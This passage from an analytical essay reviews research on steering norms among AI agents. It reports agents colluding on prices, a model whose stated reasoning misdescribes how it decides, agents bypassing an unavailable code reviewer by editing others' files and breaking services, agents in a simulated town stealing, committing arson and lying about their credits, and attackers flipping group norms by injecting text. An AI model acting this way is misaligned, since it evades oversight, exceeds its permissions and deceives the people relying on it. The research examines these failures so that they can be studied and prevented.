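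The same model ignored a longer ban in the Cournot market, which is puzzling. One possible reason is that it is easier to see how to comply in a pricing game, where a seller told not to collude can just cut its price. A firm told not to divide a market has to work out how much of each product to make. The Cournot ban also told agents to maximise their own firm's profit, which may have led them to specialise in the first place.

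A regulator may be unable to rely on a bare instruction even where it works. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that firms may have no incentive to add one, and that authorities may be unable to verify it. Reading an agent's reasoning is not a reliable substitute. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and compared the models' stated reasoning with the causes of their behaviour. The model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed how it reached its decisions. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring stated reasoning cannot be the only safeguard, so enforcers also need evidence from the market.

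### Agents that help too much

Agents in these markets had a profit motive to collude. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that bypassed a procedure even though they gained nothing by it.

Two agents work on separate tasks in the same code repository. Each can edit only the files it owns and must ask a reviewer for any other change. The reviewer approves only harmless requests. After two tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable. One agent, Alice, then needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, Bob. Bob can edit it, but doing so for Alice would bypass the review. The experimenters called such an edit a favour. Bob never needs anything from Alice, so he cannot be hoping for a favour in return.

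Across four models, agents did favours in 47% of tasks after the reviewer became unavailable. Some tasks were traps, where the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. In these traps, 44% of favours broke the service, although a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, breaking the service in at most 1.4% of its favours on traps.

Choudhury and colleagues then added rules to the prompts of one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs per rule:

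| Rule in the prompt | Tasks with a favour | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 86% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 61% |
| Do only your own task | 0% | 0% |

Alice followed the rule about requests and stopped asking Bob directly, but Bob saw her messages to the reviewer in the shared channel and made the changes anyway. The share of favours on traps that caused harm stayed at about 44%. The rule limiting agents to their own tasks stopped favours altogether because it applied to the agent that could make the change. Neither rule carried a penalty, so a rule without one may be enough if it covers the action that causes the problem and agents gain nothing by breaking it.

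But the stricter rule also stopped every harmless favour, so no requester could finish its task while the reviewer was away. The rule resembles Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic law that prevented collisions by sending every robot round the whole grid. Choudhury and colleagues describe a looser rule that lets an agent help if a reliable check shows that the change will harm nobody else. They did not test it, and such a check may be hard to build when nobody knows everyone a change could affect.

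Two other measures reduced harm in runs that consisted entirely of traps. A penalty for harmful favours cut the harmful share from 44% to 24%, and favours became somewhat less common. Telling agents which earlier edit had broken which service cut the harmful share to 21%, while favours rose from 78% to 87% of tasks. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from agents' ignorance of the consequences, which a prohibition does not correct.

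### Rules that outlast their assumptions

The original procedure in this experiment depended on the reviewer and gave agents no instructions for an outage, so they improvised. Other assumptions, such as how many turns an agent has, are harder to notice. Bob normally had 15 turns to finish each task. With eight turns, the rate of favours fell from 86% to 43%, and with four it fell to zero. Bob could still do favours with four turns, because he helped in 87% of tasks when the prompt told him to help if possible. A designer who tested the agents only under tight limits would have seen no need for a rule against favours, and would have been wrong as soon as someone relaxed the limits.

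Penalties can become outdated in the same way. If the profit from collusion grows, a fixed fine that once satisfied dS ≥ g may no longer be large enough. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone have no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The Cournot institution partly avoided this problem by setting its fines as a share of profit.

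However, its thresholds were fixed. One condition for recovery was a concentration of at most 0.65, which two firms can meet while each holds 77% of the market for a different product (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). Other checks might catch such a pair. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and suggest testing institutions for loopholes and revising them.

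After someone revises a written rule, an agent of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues propose would follow the new version without waiting for other agents to change. But someone must first notice that the old version has stopped working, and agents that follow it to the letter, as Alice did, give little sign that it has.

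## What would make steering tractable

Steering rests on assumptions of its own. A steerer can expect a chosen norm to form and last only if eight conditions hold:

1. The population can settle in more than one way. If it cannot, agents slip back as soon as the steerer stops pushing, as a trading firm would after a spell of deliberate slowness.
2. The steerer can observe the behaviour in question. Otherwise agents may change only what shows, for example by apologising for leaks instead of stopping them.
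3. The agents have a stake that the steerer can affect. Votes on Moltbook did not seem to change what agents wrote about, so an operator who handed out more votes would probably have achieved nothing.
4. The steerer has a usable model of how the agents adapt. Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents, for example, would never try honesty in the original A/B game if they started by withholding, so a reward for honesty would never reach them.
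5. The steerer acts before the norm hardens. After that, a push that would once have worked has no visible effect, because too few agents are left for a newcomer to match.
6. The budget is affordable. The sign of failure is a bill that grows with success, because the steerer has to keep paying every agent that behaves well.
7. The steerer can rank the outcomes. With a wrong ranking, a steerer can do everything else right and still move a market from a good norm to a bad one. Ranking outcomes by human welfare is a problem in its own right.
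8. The result lasts once the steerer withdraws. If it doesn't, the old behaviour returns when the payments end.

### A promise that costs nothing once it works

In the A/B game, an agent that discloses honestly (A) to a partner that withholds (B) gets 0, although withholding would have earned it 2. Suppose a marketplace operator promises 2.1 to any agent that ends up in this position. The payoffs become:

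| Payoff to an agent that plays | when the other plays A | when the other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

A is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so agents don't have to guess how many others are honest. Once every agent plays A, none of them meets a withholder, so the operator pays nothing even though the promise still stands. A flat bonus for every honest deal would instead cost more as more agents became honest.

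A smaller promise can also work if enough of the population already plays A. With a payment of 1, an agent playing A averages 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, where p is again the share that plays A. An agent playing B still averages 2 + p. A is the better choice when 2p > 1, so the payment lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half. A population that starts 60% honest then moves to general honesty instead of general withholding. The operator can drop the promise once p passes two thirds.

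By the same arithmetic, delaying steering while honesty declines increases the payment needed. The payment is just above 0.5 when 60% of the population is honest, 1 at 50%, 1.75 at 20%, and 2 when everyone withholds.

This works only because everyone being honest was already an equilibrium. Suppose the operator has misjudged the game, and withholding from an honest partner actually earns 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma version. With the promise of 2.1 in place, honesty is the better choice only while fewer than one agent in eleven is honest. The population stays at around 9% honest agents, and the operator pays about 0.17 per agent per encounter for as long as the promise lasts.

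A promised payment can also be too large. Two agents with the same owner get 8 between them by being honest with each other. If one plays A and the other B, they get 3 plus the payment, so a payment above 5 would give them a reason to mismatch on purpose.

### The steering theorem

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026) proves that promises of this kind work in far more than one small game.

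The theorem covers "no-regret" learners. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout, given what the others did, minus what it actually earned. The agent is a no-regret learner if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning algorithms meet this condition, with regret that grows like √T.

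In the steering problem, such agents play the same game for T rounds. The steerer knows the game, a limit on the agents' regret, and the target equilibrium. In each round, the steerer sets nonnegative payments that depend on what the agents do. The steerer succeeds if the average payment per round and the gap between the agents' play and the target both approach zero as T grows.

A steerer with unlimited money could buy any behaviour, but a fixed total budget is too small if the game goes on long enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents that coordinate on the worse of two equilibria, in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 1. The agents ignore the steerer whenever the payments leave that equilibrium intact. When the payments are large enough to break it, the agents play something that collects more than half a point in payments, so a budget of 10 runs out after at most 20 such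 rounds. Apart from those rounds and a 100-round warm-up, the agents stay in the worse equilibrium however long the game lasts, and their regret never exceeds the limit.

These agents are the most stubborn that the definition allows. Agents that switch to whatever earns more would respond to a small fixed budget, as in the A/B game. The result therefore limits what a steerer can guarantee, but it isn't a forecast of what usually happens.

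To restore the guarantee, the total may grow with T, as long as it grows more slowly than T and the average payment still vanishes. For games in which everyone chooses once and at the same time, the rule is short. With payoffs again between 0 and 1, and α a small bonus:

- an agent that plays the target while everyone else does too gets α;
- an agent that plays the target while somebody else departs from it gets 1 + α;
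- an agent that departs gets nothing.

No payoff exceeds 1, so the larger payment outweighs anything the agent could have gained by departing as well. The small bonus breaks ties, so playing the target beats every alternative by at least α, whatever the others do. Each departure therefore adds at least α to the agent's regret. Because regret grows slowly, departures become rare, and the large payments become rare too, since the steerer owes them only when somebody departs.

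The promise of 2.1 in the A/B game has the same effect without a separate bonus. An agent that plays B gets at least 0.1 less than it would have got with A. If its regret after T rounds is at most 2√T, it has played B in at most 20√T of them. That is 20% of the first 10,000 rounds, but only 2% of the first million. The steerer pays an agent only when its partner plays B, so over a million rounds it pays each agent an average of at most 0.042 per round.

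The guarantee is weaker for an arbitrary target, because the steerer may have to pay the bonus in every round and must shrink it as the game gets longer. When regret grows like √T, the average payment and the gap both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4). That bound falls slowly even for software, since cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

### What the steerer can see and recommend

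A negotiation has several steps, and a log of it contains only the path the agents took, not what an agent would have done if its partner had made a different offer. If the steerer could see complete strategies, the guarantee would be as good as before. But Zhang and colleagues show that steering is impossible in some games if the steerer sees only the path and no single payment may exceed a fixed cap.

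In the paper's example, n agents can each hold out for a large shared prize or settle for a small sure one. Usually chance picks one agent to choose alone, and then settling earns 1/2 and holding out earns nothing. Occasionally all of them choose in turn, and each gets 1 if they all hold out. An agent cannot tell the two situations apart. The best equilibrium is for everyone to hold out, but suppose everyone starts by settling. The steerer could pay an agent for holding out alone, but would then have to keep making that payment forever, even in the best equilibrium. The only other option is to pay an agent who goes first in the group and holds out when the next one settles. This happens so rarely that the payment has to exceed n/2. With 20 agents, that is more than ten times the largest payoff in the game.

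Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T, but the guaranteed bound then shrinks only like T^(−1/8). Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred million times as many rounds. Steering worked much better in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target in most of the benchmark games.

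Some good outcomes also require agents to do different things at different times, such as taking turns at a narrow door. Zhang and colleagues prove that vanishing payments alone cannot always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. The steerer can solve this by privately recommending an action to each agent before each move, much as a traffic light does, and setting payments to steer agents toward following the recommendations. This allows the steerer to reach a far wider class of outcomes, the Bayes-correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by disobeying its recommendation. The steerer does not need to know the best of these beforehand, because an online version of the method computes it while steering. If the steerer can see agents' full strategies, the method's error bound shrinks like T^(−1/6) over T rounds.

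Recommendations can sometimes steer agents without payments. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) simulates the Braess paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one road whose travel time equals the share of drivers on it, and one that always takes 1. With an even split, every trip takes 1.5. A shortcut that takes no time is then added between the two variable roads. Each driver saves time by using it, until everyone does and every trip takes 2.

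The drivers in the simulation were Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation. The recommender could predict how each driver would react to each possible signal, and it used those predictions to choose signals. This reliably moved even large groups towards the best outcome, and a larger set of signals gave the recommender more influence.

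However, the method exploits a weakness of these learners. When drivers are evenly split, one who took the shortcut would cut their travel time from 1.5 to 1, so the good outcome is not an equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations alone cannot steer no-regret learners, which would find the shortcut. The learners in this method would presumably find it too if the recommendations stopped.

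### Language models as learners

Whether any of this applies to language models depends first on their regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured regret in repeated decisions and repeated games. In most cases it grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and play between models approached an equilibrium. But GPT-4 failed in some simple cases, and the researchers declined to say whether language models are no-regret learners.

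GPT-4 is now far out of date, but *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still lists regret minimisation, exploration and adaptation as unsolved problems for current models. It studies one remedy, training models directly to reduce regret, but this would help a steerer only if all the developers of competing agents adopted it.

Part of the problem may be that models do not act on what they have worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's estimate of that strategy from its internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random to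 optimal play.

The models' estimates also became less responsive. By round 10, their updates matched ideal statistical ones less than half as well as they had at the start. An agent like this would react too little to a payment introduced late, which is another reason for the steerer to act early. But the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and they were much weaker than today's best.

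*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives more reason for hope. Each of Kang's agents samples one possible strategy from its prediction about a partner and responds to it. Kang proves that such agents, without special training, eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that they do not rule out their partners' true strategies from the start. However, the proof does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and that is what a steerer would want to influence.

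The most useful evidence on a strong model comes from *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026). Groups of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose positions from 0 to 15. One reward was highest at position 12, a separate bonus was available only at position 0, and agents earned a little extra for standing with their neighbours. Qian set out to test a theory that the group's average position shifts smoothly as the rewards change.

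When the bonus exceeded the best reward available at position 12, every agent went to position 0 in every run. When the reward at 12 was clearly larger, the agents gathered at or near 12. When the two were comparable, chance determined which position the group ended up at. The group didn't shift smoothly between the positions in any of the 72 runs, and Qian concludes that interventions on such groups either switch the outcome or do nothing.

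Payments could clearly influence the agents in this experiment, though one model playing 18 rounds with the payouts in its prompt is a narrow test. The result also complicates cautious steering, because a pilot with a small payment may show no effect even when a slightly larger one would have changed every agent's behavior. The promise of 1 in the A/B game has a similar threshold, with no effect at 45% honesty and its full effect at 55%.

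Agents do not always act on the payoffs stated in their prompts. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) gave four agents the roles of industrialist, government, activist and citizen in environmental policy games. In 12 of the scenarios, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and the others to allow it. When the prompts described the roles' motives, the agents almost never reached that equilibrium, even when they saw the full payoff table. When the prompts left out those descriptions but showed the payoffs, two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

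These models were small and played a single round, and their roles happened to favour the environment. But an owner who describes an agent as a loyal and secretive negotiator might cancel the effect of an operator's reward for honesty in the same way, and the operator may never see that description.

### Steering agents whose learning rule is unknown

If language models are not reliable no-regret learners, the steerer needs another account of how they adapt. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) consider agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the current rewards. They argue that this model suits agents that have limited memory or tend to rely on recent experience. One of their examples is a hunting game with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, in which cooperating gives the higher payoff once more than two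 thirds of the population cooperates, as in the A/B game.

The steerer does not know the agents' learning rule but has a list of candidates and can simulate each one. It gets only one attempt with the real agents, because it cannot reset them. Huang and colleagues use the simulations to find a payment strategy that does well on average across the list, weighing closeness to the target against cost. The strategy takes account of everything that has happened so far, so the agents' reactions to early payments help reveal which rule they follow, and later payments adjust. If the list is long, the steerer first chooses payments to help identify the rule, then pushes the agents towards the target.

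The guarantee depends on the true rule being on the list. Huang and colleagues also judge success by the agents' strategies at the final step and do not require the target to be an equilibrium. If it isn't one, the agents could reach it on schedule and abandon it as soon as the payments stop.

For language models, one candidate for the list is Flint and colleagues' table of a model's responses to every possible record, though it covers only a choice between two words. Another is the set of equations in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) for how an agent's effective payoffs change during a game, for instance as the end approaches or when an opponent stops cooperating. These equations may fail in new settings because they come partly from the agents' written reasoning, which Lee and Park found can misdescribe how a model decides.

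*LLM Active Alignment* (2026) predicts the equilibrium directly, skipping the learning process. It proposes that a social media platform could use such predictions to adjust incentives and improve social welfare. The calculation requires that an agent's gains from changing its own strategy never accelerate. It also assumes that the agents reach the predicted equilibrium. Qian's groups suggest that this assumption is least safe when two outcomes are about equally attractive.

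### Hayek's knowledge argument

Friedrich Hayek's doubts about central planning, which he set out most famously in a 1945 essay, raise a more basic objection. Applied to norms among agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Which arrangement is best depends on facts about particular times, places and purposes, and these facts lie scattered among the participants.
2. The participants cannot pass most of them on to a central authority, because the facts change quickly and people often know them only as a skill or a hunch.
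3. Anyone who chooses an arrangement from the centre needs those facts to choose well.
4. So a central choice will usually be worse than what the participants arrive at themselves, guided by signals such as prices.

Knowledge is scattered among AI agents too, since only an owner knows what that owner wants from a deal. The claim that such knowledge is hard to pass on is weaker for software than for people, because an operator can log, copy and test agents, though it still can't learn what their owners want. Legislation needs these facts more than steering does, because someone who steers by rewarding honesty can leave the details to the agents.

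The conclusion also requires that participants left to themselves reach a good outcome, which the premises do not establish. In the A/B game, the population can settle on general withholding even when every agent knows everything about its own situation.

The steerer still has to know something about the agents' preferences. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn them without asking the agents. With a single agent, the steerer repeatedly lowers the payment for whatever the agent has just done and raises it for the alternatives. Over many rounds, the average payments come to cancel out the agent's preferences, so the steerer can infer the preferences from those averages.

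In the A/B game, the payment for A ends up 2 above the payment for B if the partner always withholds, and 1 below it if the partner is always honest. These two numbers give the threshold of 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. With several agents, the steerer pays all but one to stick to particular actions, studies the remaining one, then moves on to the next. Once the steerer has learned the game, it switches to a method like the one in the steering theorem. This works for any no-regret learners, and it answers much of Hayek's second premise, because the agents reveal the relevant facts by acting on them.

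But behaviour reveals only the differences between the payoffs of an agent's options. If we add 5 to both payoffs that an agent can get when its partner withholds, each agent chooses as before and the steerer learns the same two numbers, even though each agent now gets 7 if everyone withholds and still gets 4 if everyone is honest. A steerer can therefore learn how to move the agents without learning which outcome is better, even for the agents themselves. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* takes the steerer's objective as given, so the ranking of outcomes has to come from somewhere else.

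Scale is another obstacle. The number of rounds the steerer needs grows with the number of possible combinations of actions, which exceeds a billion for 30 agents with two actions each. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* includes a proof that no method can do fundamentally better in general. A marketplace in which every pair of agents plays the same small game should be much easier, since the steerer can learn from a few pairs.

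The game must also stay the same while the steerer learns it. Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons it might not: large deployments create unprecedented situations, and agents change their behaviour when they expect someone to predict it. For instance, an agent might give up earnings now to get larger payments later. Its regret would grow, so the guarantees would not cover it.

Learning takes time as well, and a norm may become entrenched in the meantime. Trivedi and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harm becomes undeniable only after the technology is too entrenched to correct easily. An operator can avoid some of the delay by making a cruder promise. The payment rule for simultaneous choices requires only the target and an upper limit on what an agent can earn, not the individual payoffs. An operator who knows that general honesty is an equilibrium, and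 that payoffs in the A/B game lie between 0 and 4, can promise 4.1 immediately. That is nearly twice what is necessary, but the operator still pays nothing once every agent is honest.

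## Steering by changing the agents or the mix of agents

Payments leave the agents themselves unchanged, but a steerer can also change them through training or change which agents are in the population. A developer can retrain its own models but not a rival's. A marketplace operator usually can't retrain anyone's model, but it decides which agents to admit and can add some of its own.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

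The simplest change to the mix is to add a committed minority. Ashery and colleagues did this in the two-letter version of the naming game. They started each group in full agreement on one letter, with only matches on that letter in every agent's record. Then they added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to the new letter; otherwise, it settled into a mixed state.

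The share of committed agents needed to change a group's letter ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Groups were harder to move away from the letter they usually settled on by themselves, and Llama 3.1 groups left the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

A simple calculation shows why a minority can be enough. Suppose each agent remembers its last five partners and uses whichever letter most of them used. If a share x of the population uses the new letter, the chance that at least three of the five partners did is

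f(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

If committed agents make up a share c, the new letter's share of the population moves towards c + (1 − c)f(x). When c is 10%, fewer than 1% of the ordinary agents switch at first, and the new letter stalls at about 11%. When c is 20%, about 6% of the ordinary agents switch at first, which raises the new letter's share to nearly 25%. Then 10% of the ordinary agents use it, and its share keeps rising until everyone does. The tipping point, at about 16.5%, is well below half because random pairing sometimes gives an agent three committed partners out of five, and each agent that switches then influences others. Committed agents shrink the old convention's basin of attraction, which disappears beyond the tipping point.

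The tipping point rises with memory, from about 11% for agents that remember three partners to 24% for those that remember twelve. Ashery and colleagues gave their Llama 3 agents a memory of three encounters and the other models five, so the models differ somewhat less than the range from 2% to 67% suggests. But memory alone would produce tipping points between 11% and 16.5%, so most of the spread must come from how the models respond to what they remember.

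Ashery and colleagues describe a convention's basin by its width and its pull, which is how strongly the group returns after a disturbance. Llama 3.1 agents often strayed from their favoured letter but came back to it. Llama 3 agents hardly strayed when left alone, but a single committed agent disturbed them far more, so a group that looks settled may still be easy to tip.

The same calculation applies to the A/B game, where the threshold is two thirds. An agent that remembers five partners needs four of them to have been honest before it chooses honesty. A population that starts out withholding tips towards honesty when about 40% of its agents are committed to it. If each agent instead knew the average behaviour of the whole population, the required share would be 67%.

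Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, ran the naming game with 194 people in ten online groups. Pairs of players named a pictured face, with money at stake. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used another. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, the new name reached at least 72%. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name took hold only in the group with the extra one.

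The players behaved as though they remembered about twelve encounters, and for that memory length the calculation above also gives about a quarter. Theory and experiment match well here, though ten groups is a small sample. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value, and the results with language models support this.

### The same lever in an attacker's hands

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the new convention is better than the old one. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could push a norm onto a group by injecting text that changes how some of its agents behave.

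An operator that wants to prevent this has to count owners rather than accounts. Moltbook had so many registered accounts per owner that a handful of people could have supplied a quarter of the agents in most discussions. In the calculation with a memory of five, making 10% of the agents permanently loyal to the old letter raises the share of agents an attacker needs only from 16.5% to about 18%. Extending every agent's memory from five partners to twelve raises that share to 24%, but also makes a bad convention harder to replace.

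Attackers can flip a population's convention more easily when they move around and have more time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates simple agents that copy the majority of their neighbours. Committed agents that stayed in one place needed to be roughly 25% of the population, but those that moved between neighbourhoods even slightly needed only about a tenth of that. In many configurations, the population always flipped if the simulation ran long enough. These agents are much simpler than language models, but the result suggests watching for accounts that spread one message across many communities. It also suggests not relying on short tests such as those by Ashery and colleagues, in which most groups had only 30 rounds to flip.

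*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a test that operators could borrow before releasing a system. The procedure is to plant committed agents among language models and search for the smallest share that flips the group in at least half of 200 runs. This is done with the planted agents in the best-connected positions, the worst-connected positions and random ones. Operators should test the particular norm they want to protect, because the same group can defend one convention well and give up another almost at once. The safest arrangement is one in which the models drift back to the desired norm unaided.

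### Making some agents bolder

Committed agents ignore payoffs. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, studied a milder change, where a planner makes some agents more willing to take risks. Their example has the same payoffs as the A/B game. Honesty is the risky choice because it earns 4 or nothing, while withholding earns 3 or 2.

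An agent with risk attitude β values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) ln E[e^(βZ)]

where E is the average over the partners it might meet. A positive β gives extra weight to the best outcomes and a negative β to the worst. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average. Suppose 30% of the population is honest, so that honesty earns 1.2 on average and withholding earns 2.3. A bold agent with β = 2 values them at 3.4 and 2.5, and chooses honesty. A cautious agent with β = −0.5 values them at 0.6 and 2.3, and withholds. The bold agent prefers honesty once about 2% of the population is honest. A neutral agent needs 67%, and the cautious one 88%.

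In the model, agents reconsider one at a time. Each normally picks the choice it values more, but occasionally picks the other by mistake. When mistakes are rare, a population with two stable outcomes spends nearly all its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave than to reach. In a population of 100 neutral agents, that outcome is withholding, because 67 agents must err before honesty becomes the better choice when all withhold, while only 34 must err before withholding becomes the better choice when all are honest.

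Mohammadi and colleagues give the planner two controls. The intervention *share* is the fraction of agents that the planner modifies, and the *intensity* is how far it raises their β. Suppose the planner makes n of the 100 neutral agents very bold. These turn honest after a few mistakes, but the rest still wait until 67 agents are honest, so 67 − n of them have to err. Undoing general honesty still takes 34 errors, so honesty prevails only if 67 − n is below 34, which means modifying at least 34 agents. Making the modified agents even bolder does not reduce this number, because the others still wait for 67 honest agents.

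Modifying a large share of the agents cannot make up for low intensity either. If the modified agents become honest only when more than half the population is honest, the population still leaves general honesty more easily than it reaches it, even when the planner modifies nearly everyone. In this game, β has to rise from zero to about 0.28 to lower the modified agents' threshold to one half, and to about 0.57 before modifying just over a third of the population is enough to reverse this.

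A planner that uses enough intensity but too small a share can do harm. The table shows what happens in a large population of neutral agents when the planner raises some of them to β = 2:

| Share made bolder | Long-run outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Everyone withholds | 2 |
| 4% to 33% | Bold agents are honest, the rest withhold | 1.92 to 2 |
| Above 33% | Everyone is honest | 4 |

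Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the middle case with a population that is 30% bold and 70% cautious. Its average payoff is 1.97, which is less than if everyone withheld. All the agents would prefer general honesty, yet each is already making the choice it values most. The average loss is small, but the bold agents bear all of it. They get 1.2 each, while the cautious agents, which withhold, get 2.3 because they sometimes meet an honest partner. The owners of the bold agents would have good reason to change them back.

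Adding bold agents takes more of them than modifying existing ones. In a population of 100 neutral agents, the planner can either make 34 of them bold or add 51 bold ones. Each added agent raises the bold share by less because it enlarges the population without reducing the number of neutral agents. A developer with a third of the market could in principle make the change through an update, whereas an outsider would have to add about half as many agents as already exist.

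The bigger problem is that Mohammadi and colleagues don't guarantee how long the change will take. If a population with 34 bold agents starts out withholding, 33 of the 66 neutral agents have to err at once before the rest follow. If each errs 1% of the time, the chance of this happening at any given moment is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A planner who can't wait that long has to modify 67 agents, or combine the 34 with a payment. Once 34% of agents are honest, temporarily promising about 1.5 to any honest agent that meets a withholder is enough to make the neutral agents stop withholding.

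Language models also have no β that a developer can set. Training might make them bolder, but an agent that has learned to risk trusting a partner might also take more risks with its owner's money.

### What the choice of model changes

Someone who cannot adjust an agent's dispositions can still choose among models that already differ. Vallinder and Hughes compared models by having agents play the donor game over successive generations. In this game, one agent gives up something so that another gains more. The group does best if all agents give, but each agent keeps more for itself by not giving. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the level of cooperation differed by model, and that the option of giving up resources to punish others helped the agents running one of the models keep cooperating.

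Piedrahita and colleagues had agents play a public goods game, in which members can contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared among everyone, including those who contributed nothing. The agents could join an institution that punished free-riders. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often stayed out of the institution and contributed little, while some models without that step joined and cooperated. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the rankings are out of date. The public goods result is still a useful warning, because free-riding earns an individual agent the most, and better reasoning may make an agent more likely to notice this.

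The most elaborate comparison comes from the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with over 120 tools, lasting memories and a town hall where they could vote on new rules. A constitution prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but agents had the tools to steal, punch and burn down buildings. Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four. The crime counts below come from Euronews (2026), and the rest from Akkil and colleagues:

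| Model | Crimes in its own town | Agents alive at the end | Offences per 100 actions, own town | Offences per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | over 680 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok town lost all its agents within four days. In the mixed town, three of the ten survived.

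Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on its neighbours. Their best evidence is that Grok's offence rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town than in the all-Grok town, which they take as a sign that law-abiding neighbours restrained it. Another possible explanation is that the most combative character, Anchor, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town from Emergence AI's published material and filled it with agents running on a later Grok model. In two of their studies, Anchor, whose profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% to 90% of the crimes. But the change in Anchor's model can't fully explain Grok's lower offence rate, because in the all-Grok town a risk researcher named Kade also offended in 3.6% of its actions.

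The Gemini agents in the mixed town varied just as much in their behaviour. Two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 offences, while Anchor, despite its profile, committed only three. Neither the model nor the profile is enough to predict what an agent will do.

Some of the differences between towns may also be due to chance. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one run per town. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues repeated an identical set-up without enforcement three times, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. The difference between no crimes and more than 680 is probably real, but the small changes in Claude's and GPT-5-mini's rates could easily be noise.

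### Are well-aligned agents enough?

If the choice of model matters this much, perhaps developers need only make each agent behave well, and good norms will follow. Emergence World supports this view. Claude's town had the same rules as the others and no crimes. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, while the two Gemini agents living alongside them committed 216. Akkil and colleagues count this rise from zero as a sign that living among badly behaved agents affects Claude too, but the evidence is very weak because one agent committed all three offences.

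I think the view is largely right in principle for prohibitions, because an agent can refuse to steal no matter what its neighbours do, and if every agent refuses, nobody steals.

It also has to cover everything that matters. Claude's town had 18 confirmed cases of deception, the most of any town. In most of them, an agent announced that it had run out of credits and needed one to survive, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Anyone who counted only crimes would have judged these agents better aligned than they were.

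Coordination is harder, because the right action depends on what others do. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they never voted, failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. In the naming game, groups came to prefer one of two letters even though their members had no preference individually. In Mohammadi and colleagues' mixed population, the agents all agree on which outcome is best but still do not reach it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that agents can be perfectly loyal to owners who want different things, so loyalty to owners does not align the agents with one another.

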